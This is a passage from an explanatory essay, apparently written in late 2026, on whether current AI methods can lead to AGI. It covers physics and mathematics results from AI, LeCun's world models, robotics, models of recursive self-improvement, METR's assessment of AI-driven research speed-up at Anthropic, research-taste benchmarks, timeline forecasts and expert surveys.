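The models trained on old text are also tiny by current standards. With 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations to train:

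6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

That is roughly 25,000 times less than xAI used for Grok 4. Much of the old text also came from error-filled scans. In controlled tests, text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as text typed by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. The failures so far are therefore weak evidence of what a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra would do with the knowledge of 1911, and there may not be enough old text to train one with current methods.

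### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Another way to test a model is to give it simulated data and see whether it finds the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws of motion and gravity, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 to predict the next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

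Kepler could predict orbits too, from the geometric fact that planets move in ellipses. Newton's theory also explained why they do, and it applied to falling apples and tides. To find out which kind of knowledge their model had, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on a planet. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, those examples should have been enough for it to get other forces right. But it got them badly wrong, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they found a nonsensical one, and a different one for each group of solar systems they tried.

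The same method gave similar results for the board game Othello. A model trained on lists of moves had learned which moves were legal next, but it tended to treat two different positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models learn rules of thumb that work for the training task but don't carry over to other tasks.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford trace much of the orbit model's failure to how Vafa's team encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. An untrained transformer has no information about which tokens stand for neighbouring bins, so it has to learn this from the data. Vafa's model had only partly learned it. Without an accurate representation of where objects are, a model can't work out the distance between them,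 which it needs for the law of gravity.

Liu's team made three changes. They gave the model ordinary coordinates instead of tokens. They added random noise to the positions during training, so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors. Then they cut its context to the most recent positions. The last change mattered because, in Newton's theory, two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

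next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its position relative to the sun. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can predict the rest without calculating the acceleration, by fitting an ellipse and continuing it. The model did this when it had a long context, but when it had a short one, the researchers found Newtonian forces in its internal representations.

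A transformer can find Newton's forces, which counts against the claim that prediction never leads to deeper concepts. But people chose the changes, and they knew which law they were looking for. The assumption that only the recent past matters is exactly right for orbits but would be wrong for predicting a patient's health. Nor was scale an easy substitute for these choices. In Liu's tests with 7,000 bins, adding data helped less and less, and representing each token with a longer list of numbers made little difference or even hurt. To discover unknown laws, a system would have to choose its own simplifying assumptions or try many of them.

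Today's large models have learned Newton's laws from text and apply them well. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong, and only 12 contained real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). After the researchers repaired the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%. Believers in the abstraction barrier would expect this, since people have already worked out these concepts.

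### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics is a better place to look for new ideas from AI, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. AI systems proved many new results in 2026, including some that experts had tried to prove for decades.

The method taught in school for multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about *n*³ steps when each has *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to cut each matrix into quarters and combine the quarters with seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this on ever smaller quarters takes about *n*^2.81 steps. Later researchers brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many of them expected the best possible value to be 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent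 of 9/4 in October and added a proof in November that no method can do better.

| Method or limit | Exponent | Work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before October 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI's method, and the true limit | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Highest limit anyone had proved before | 2 | 4 times |

People had defined the exponent, invented the trick of repeating a method on smaller blocks, and built Lean, the proof checker in which OpenAI formalised the result. The faster method and the proof of the limit were both new, and the limit is more surprising. The best limit previously proved was 2, which follows simply from having to write down *n*² answers. The result also contradicted what many experts believed, so the AI wasn't just repeating the prevailing opinion.

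The other case, from physics, concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory successfully for half a century, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. One common approach is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, where every calculation is finite, and then show that the results converge as the grid gets finer. The mathematician Tadeusz Bałaban spent years on parts of this problem in the 1980s. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the theory exists. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

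This completes half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, writing for the committee, say that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. People had also decided, decades earlier, what conditions a quantum theory must satisfy to count as well defined. The AI worked out how to get from there to a proof, which mathematicians had failed to do for a generation.

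These results rule out the crude version of the second premise, that models can only rearrange what they have read in fairly obvious ways. They leave the more careful version open, because in both cases people had posed an exact question, so the models didn't have to find one, and a proof checker could confirm the answer. The results are also consistent with Zahavy's argument, since he expected AI to be good at proving things from given premises.

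But long proofs often need their own concepts. A mathematician defines an intermediate object because it makes the problem manageable, and occasionally the object turns out to matter more than the problem. Évariste Galois used groups to study equations, and groups are now used throughout mathematics and physics. Another AI result, in May, disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT professor and one of Vafa's co-authors, called it real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some new, small abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. Mullainathan added that the AI had still combined ideas already present in the mathematical literature.

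If the barrier were gradual, one would expect to see small abstractions first. If mathematicians start using definitions from AI proofs on unrelated problems, that will be much better evidence than another solved conjecture. Most of the 2026 results are too recent for this to have happened.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun thinks language is the wrong place to start. In his talks he often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. In his view, the child learns from this visual data how objects behave, which text mostly leaves out because everybody already knows it. Critics reply that most of the visual data is redundant, and that children born blind grow up just as intelligent.

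LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted in a certain way. Much of a video is unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so it is hard to build a world model in the obvious way, by training a network to predict video directly. A network that must predict one value for each pixel will average the possibilities and produce a blur, and a network that generates sharp leaves uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter.

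His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. An encoder, *f*, turns what the system sees into a list of numbers. A second network, *g*, then predicts the list for something the system can't see, such as a hidden part of the picture or the next second of video. Training reduces

error = |*g*(*f*(*x*), *z*) − *f*(*y*)|²

Here *x* is the visible part, *y* is the hidden part, and *z* is extra information, such as the position of the hidden part or the action a robot is about to take. Because the error compares lists of numbers instead of pixels, the encoder can omit a tree's leaves and still record that there is a tree.

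This freedom also allows the network to reduce the error to zero without learning anything, by making *f* give the same list for everything. Designers prevent this, for example by computing *f*(*y*) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or by penalising encoders whose outputs are too similar. Language models don't have this problem, because the next token in a text is fixed. They also don't produce blurs, since they give a probability to every possible token and then pick one. LeCun's objection to predicting details is therefore much stronger for video than for text.

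He also objects to predicting tokens because even rare mistakes add up over a long answer, as they do over a job with many steps. But he assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, and reasoning models often correct their own. They could hardly have produced the long proofs of 2026 otherwise.

The best-known test of JEPA on robots is V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran, Adrien Bardes and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published in 2025. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to teach the system the effects of actions. To do a task, the system is given a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements as lists of numbers, and begins the movement whose list is closest to the list for the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it moved a cup to the right place in 80% of attempts and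 a box in 65%. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a comparable system that generated video.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to develop world models. In March, he and several colleagues published LeWorldModel, which has about 15 million weights and learns directly from pixels in a few hours on a single processor. One simple penalty during training keeps it from giving every image the same representation. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained encoders and does about as well on simple simulated control tasks.

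These are good results for so little data and computation, but all the tasks are short. Nobody has shown a JEPA planning a week of work or discovering a physical law. Its supporters also lack scaling curves comparable to those that language model developers can show investors. Switching completely to such a design would be a paradigm shift, but developers could also add a learned world model to a language model. Zahavy suggests something similar, since he thinks physically consistent world models could supply the sensory experience from which Einstein-style jumps start.

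### Robots in late 2026

Robots test whether a model can apply what it has learned to real objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), published in November, describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that is the rate for each part, the robot would handle 20 parts in a row without a mistake only 44% of the time. Still, it was working on real production lines rather than at a laboratory table, and the models behind such robots were developed from the same Gemini family as Google's chatbot.

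General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This suggests that models trained largely on text learn something useful about the physical world. However, the model failed the other 39 attempts even though the simulation involved no hardware wear or risk of injury.

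Practice is harder to arrange for robots than for programmers. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need about four months to collect a million hours of experience, and people would have to clean up after them. Robots can practise much faster in a simulator, but they also learn from its errors about friction, soft materials and other things that are hard to model. Developers therefore pretrain models on video and text to reduce how much practice a robot needs. V-JEPA 2, for example, was pretrained on video and then used 62 hours of robot data.

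### Why experiments set the pace

Even a system that was very good at forming new concepts would have to find out which of them were true. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck and describe three causes. Some processes, such as chemical reactions, take a fixed time; moving and building things also takes time; and some systems, such as living organisms and the weather, are too complicated to simulate precisely for long.

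A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a research project spends a share *f* of its time on thinking and the rest on experiments, and that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With thinking a thousand times faster:

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
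| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 99% | 91 times |

Mathematics is near the bottom of the table, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in that field. A drug that patients must take for two years before doctors know whether it works is near the top.

The formula doesn't account for how better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. A good theorist picks an experiment that decides between two theories and skips many that wouldn't. If AI halved the number of experiments in the second row, the speed-up would double to four times. Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. Zhang describes systems in which an AI plans the experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI uses the results to form its next hypothesis. Simulation helps where scientists already know the laws, but it can't reveal a law that is missing from the simulator.

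General relativity was tested against both existing data and new observations. When Einstein finished the theory in 1915, he could immediately check it against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before. An AI system with today's archives of scientific data could do many such checks. But the theory also predicted how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers needed a total solar eclipse to measure that, and more thinking could not have made one happen sooner. A 1914 expedition to Crimea, which would have tested Einstein's earlier prediction of half as much bending, failed because war broke out. Astronomers finally made the measurement in May 1919.

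## Whether AI systems can find the missing steps themselves

Even if no larger version of today's models could reach AGI, current methods might still lead to it by producing systems good enough at AI research to discover whatever is missing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Researchers call this loop recursive improvement, and by late 2026 AI companies had begun to publish measurements of it.

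*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research process that combines AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. This is more ordinary than the single program rewriting itself that people often imagine. The process is recursive if the improvements from one round increase the capacity to make improvements in the next. A company can use AI for more and more of its work without meeting that condition.

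### How AI systems help to build their successors

Most directly, an AI agent can speed up the software that runs a model on its chips, or change the network's architecture and test the change on small models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that the room for improvement varies a lot. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, but some algorithms have become more efficient by orders of magnitude. An agent can time a program in seconds, but the benefits of a new architecture may show only in large models.

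AI systems can also improve training data. DeepSeek's models already build programming tasks, and a stronger model can write harder ones and produce more correct solutions for the next model to learn from. This works best where a verifier can check the solutions.

Finally, agents can divide the work. One can search the literature while others write code, run experiments and look for mistakes, so no single agent needs all of a researcher's abilities. But the steps that people still do can hold up the rest, just as slow experiments limit a scientist who thinks quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

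### When growth fades and when it accelerates

Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because each discovery can make the next one harder. A simplified version of their model is

*g* = *k* × *R*/*A*^β

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *g* is its growth rate. Efficiency doubles when training to a given level of ability takes half as much computation. *R* is research effort, which includes people, AI systems that do research, and the chips they use for experiments. The constant *k* converts effort into progress, and β sets how quickly research gets harder.

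If better algorithms produce AI systems that do more research, effort rises with efficiency:

*R* = *R*₀ × *A*^*s*

*R*₀ is the effort when *A* is 1, and *s* is how strongly efficiency raises effort. Substituting this into the first formula makes *g* proportional to *A*^(*s* − β). Growth therefore fades if *s* is less than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and accelerates if *s* is greater.

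Suppose that efficiency and research effort have both been growing threefold a year. Each doubling of efficiency has then taken twice as much effort as the one before, so β is 1. Now the company stops hiring and buying chips, so that any extra effort has to come from better AI. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Research effort after each doubling of efficiency | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
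|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into five years. Something the formula leaves out would have to prevent this.

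Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the real loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that each point had raised it by roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, about 60% of the threshold. That is close to the row in which effort grows 1.5 times, where progress slows down without more people and chips. But they found evidence that the figure had been rising, and they didn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

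The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small-scale pretraining, to tenfold a year, for pretraining and post-training together. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year while effort grew threefold, each doubling of efficiency would have taken only 1.4 times as much effort as the one before, and progress in the 1.5-times row would accelerate.

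An acceleration can also end. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Making the first half free would only halve the total cost, and further progress would depend on the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above one, a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. Fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above one, because a company with enough people and chips can advance quickly even if each gain leads to a smaller one. The number can also be above one without anyone noticing, if the gains grow too slowly at first.

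The time needed to build each new model limits the speed of the loop. If each four-month cycle multiplies a gain by 1.5, the gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5³, or about 3.4, in a year, however much research happens between models. Companies can also amplify each other's progress. Suppose that each of two companies turns a gain of 1 into a gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

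### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. For eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

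METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
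| AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The baseline period begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, whose arrival Epoch AI links to faster progress. Some of the apparent doubling may therefore also come from including those slower early months in the baseline.

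The shape of the data is also open to argument. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart with separate lines for Anthropic's larger models, and fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump could come from training a bigger model, without AI having done more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a one-time jump, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out as the whole explanation.

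METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

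METR depends on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also had reasons to be cautious about the result. Its safety policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI doubles the earlier rate of progress, and in August it announced that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

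The private version of that August report was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3, so the data don't show whether Anthropic was above or below two, but they make a substantial acceleration likely. METR also saw the unpublished evidence, which adds some weight to its judgement that AI is the main cause.

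### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a bias in those models could affect it. Claude's share of the discoveries may also differ from its share of the work.

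If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that the real speed-up for Anthropic's researchers must be far larger. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Training computation isn't growing faster because of AI, so algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If they normally provide half to two-thirds of overall progress, they have to advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.
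2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and computation for experiments doesn't increase, the work has to speed up by the square of the required gain. Using a slightly wider range of 2 to 3 for the algorithms, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the speed-up needed after several months is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

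The second step depends on an unconfirmed assumption. If researchers' work had twice as much influence as experiments, for example, it would need to speed up only about 3 to 5 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support the argument. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, it thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

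A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over or accelerates at least 90% of what used to fill a researcher's time. Claude's 26% share is consistent with this, because Claude may also do most of the work on projects that people lead. The answer therefore depends heavily on what a company counts as AI doing research.

OpenAI is more cautious about the overall effect. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and reported that its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments. But it didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined tasks, so reaching that goal includes automating much of the work of choosing the tasks.

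### Choosing the next experiment

Finding a missing step takes more than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose useful experiments and learn from the results. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks include selecting training text and fine-tuning a model. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that differences in programming ability would not affect the result.

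Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same chip time and the same coding agent. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123.

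But the quality of the models' final results kept doubling every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Newer models therefore reach a given result much sooner, which saves a lot of computation, but the best result they reach within the budget is improving more slowly. To find a missing part of AI, a system may need to reach better results more than it needs to reach the same results sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts, and some changed a part's structure. None included a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did the roughly 1,600 other experiments they checked from the best runs. None of the human submissions included one either; 20% used a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part's structure. The results therefore seem to offer only limited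 support to people who doubt that AI can invent, because a short task on one chip may not require an invention.

The tasks were also more clearly defined than most research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, while the strongest human attempts measured the random variation at the start.

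TasteVal also gives the model a problem to solve. Choosing a problem is a different skill, and models seem weaker at it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The researchers could be wrong about which proposal would work, but METR found similar weaknesses when it asked models to design evaluations and make other research judgements.

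### From twice as fast to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call the assessment the biggest single reason for the change. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who had expected this soonest, previously put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%.

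They first estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is a fair reading of METR's central figures. Speed-ups multiply, so 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. But the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the two ends of METR's range, and 1.3 for the estimate that includes all developers.

Lifland and colleagues compare the figure with the group's own model. Kokotajlo's version, which predicted the fastest progress, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They therefore keep only the simulated futures in which it happens. In these, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The forecast moves later if they also require the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May.

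This treats the measurement as correct, although the model considered it very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if the true figure were lower. Starting from the model's 4%, the chance that it is real would rise to only about 14%:

(0.04 × 0.6)/(0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 0.14

The group has good reason to doubt the original 4%, since there is evidence of faster progress from sources besides METR. But if the model was badly wrong about the past three months, its remaining simulations are weak evidence about the next twelve. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

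They also extend several trends without using the full model:

| Trend | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Improvement in choosing and interpreting research | July or September 2027 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the trends use data from the same company over the same year. A steep rise in automation may slow once AI has taken over the easier tasks. But these simple trends also leave out any further acceleration as AI does more of the research, so progress could be faster than projected.

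Lifland and colleagues also forecast a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, not just AI research, before 2028. For that to happen, progress in AI research would have to spread to other kinds of work, including work without a clear score. METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, so it supports this forecast much less than the one about AI research.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the loop depends on how much of the work people still do. When they put TasteVal's trend into the model by Cunningham and colleagues and assumed that AI ran all the research, algorithmic progress sustained itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Automating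 most of a research company may therefore produce much less acceleration than automating the last part.

### Reasons the loop could stall

One objection is that sustaining progress can require more and more research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, with each successive doubling requiring roughly 15% more effort than the last. AI companies have also had to increase their effort quickly. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

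The loop can continue even as research gets harder. If each doubling of chip density had also increased the effective number of researchers by more than 15%, progress on chips would have accelerated. Better chips didn't create more chip designers, but better AI models can do more of the research, and a company can run many copies of them. Bloom's results can't show whether AI research effort can grow faster than the difficulty, so that has to be measured.

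Experiments are a more immediate constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, in the way Cotra assumes, making the work alone ten times faster makes discovery only about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computation and the chips are already busy, faster work doesn't speed up discovery at all. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu studied which assumption is closer to the truth, with inconclusive results.

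The best reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a large company, replacing expert choices with Opus 5.5's would help as much as making each experiment run 2.3 times as fast. That would be a big improvement, but it would happen only once unless judgement kept improving. TasteVal's experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, so they can't show whether the same advantage holds across thousands of chips. Computing power will also limit experiments more if its growth slows in the next few years, as Epoch AI expects.

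Critics also point out that more code doesn't mean more discovery. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's assessment avoids this problem by measuring the resulting models, whose scores would not rise just because the company wrote more code.

However, the scores mostly cover work that is easy to specify. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. The loop could run on narrow abilities alone, making training ever cheaper and raising benchmark scores without similar progress in judgement. Cheaper training would still let developers try more ways of improving judgement, but they would need a way to tell which ones worked.

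The most fundamental objection is that systems built with current methods may be unable to invent their successors, a sceptical view that Sarma and colleagues describe. Zahavy's argument about Einstein would also apply if the missing step requires a new explanation rather than a new combination of known methods.

Past breakthroughs in AI suggest that combining known ideas can produce major advances. The transformer is built around attention, which translation systems had already used, and OpenAI's o1 combined reinforcement learning with written reasoning. In TasteVal, models already combine and modify known parts. If the next advance is also a combination, a system could find it without forming a radically new concept.

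An AI system that came up with a missing idea would still have to recognise its value. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. An agent that ranked ideas by one small test could therefore overlook the best one. It could train models of several sizes and fit a scaling curve, as human researchers do, but this takes more computation for every idea.

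AI systems are most likely to find a missing part if researchers can write a good test for it. For continual learning, a test could put an agent through months of simulated office work, then check what it had learned and forgotten. Agents could use it to test thousands of designs, although each trial might be slow and expensive. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new concept will matter in twenty years. AI research may therefore produce systems that match a competent worker well before it produces systems with the originality that ASI might need.

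## What experts believe, and how earlier claims about the path turned out

Nobody has yet shown whether any steps are missing on the path to more capable AI, or whether AI systems can find them on their own. Expert opinion can be useful here, because AI researchers know which ideas have already failed, and a few have used models that the public hasn't seen. But most of them form their opinions from the same public scaling curves and benchmark scores, so a poll of 1,000 researchers provides much less than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

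### The 76% who doubted scaling

In a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI 2025). Sceptics cite this figure more often than any other. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

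Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% (some 260 people) answered those on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The 76% figure is therefore probably based on far fewer than 475 people, and those with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

It isn't clear what the respondents thought they were rejecting. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and few people used agents. Someone who took "scaling up" to mean building larger pretrained models could answer "very unlikely" and still not be surprised by GPT-6 Astra, which also relies on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* interprets the question in this narrow way, as one about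 enlarging language models, and presents reasoning models as a sign that progress could continue anyway.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) uses a much wider definition, counting any known technique as current as long as it involves no "qualitatively new ideas". The transformer and reinforcement learning both existed in 2019, so by that definition most of what developers have done since applies current methods. The survey shows that most respondents expected AGI to need something more than scaling, but not whether developers have since added it.

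RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough. About 62% of those asked thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Today's systems are already hybrids to some extent, since a model that runs a program or checks a proof in Lean is using symbolic software. But the neural network still controls what gets written and when it is checked, so symbolic AI probably has a smaller role than these respondents expected.

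Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the report, gave Live Science a more specific reason for doubt. Current networks are feedforward circuits, which pass information in one direction through a fixed number of layers. Some concepts need a procedure that can repeat any number of times. In the board game Go, for example, a player may have to follow a chain of connected stones across the board. A feedforward circuit can only approximate such a concept, and must be enormous to do even that. Russell's evidence is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the best programs, using a strategy that another computer had discovered.

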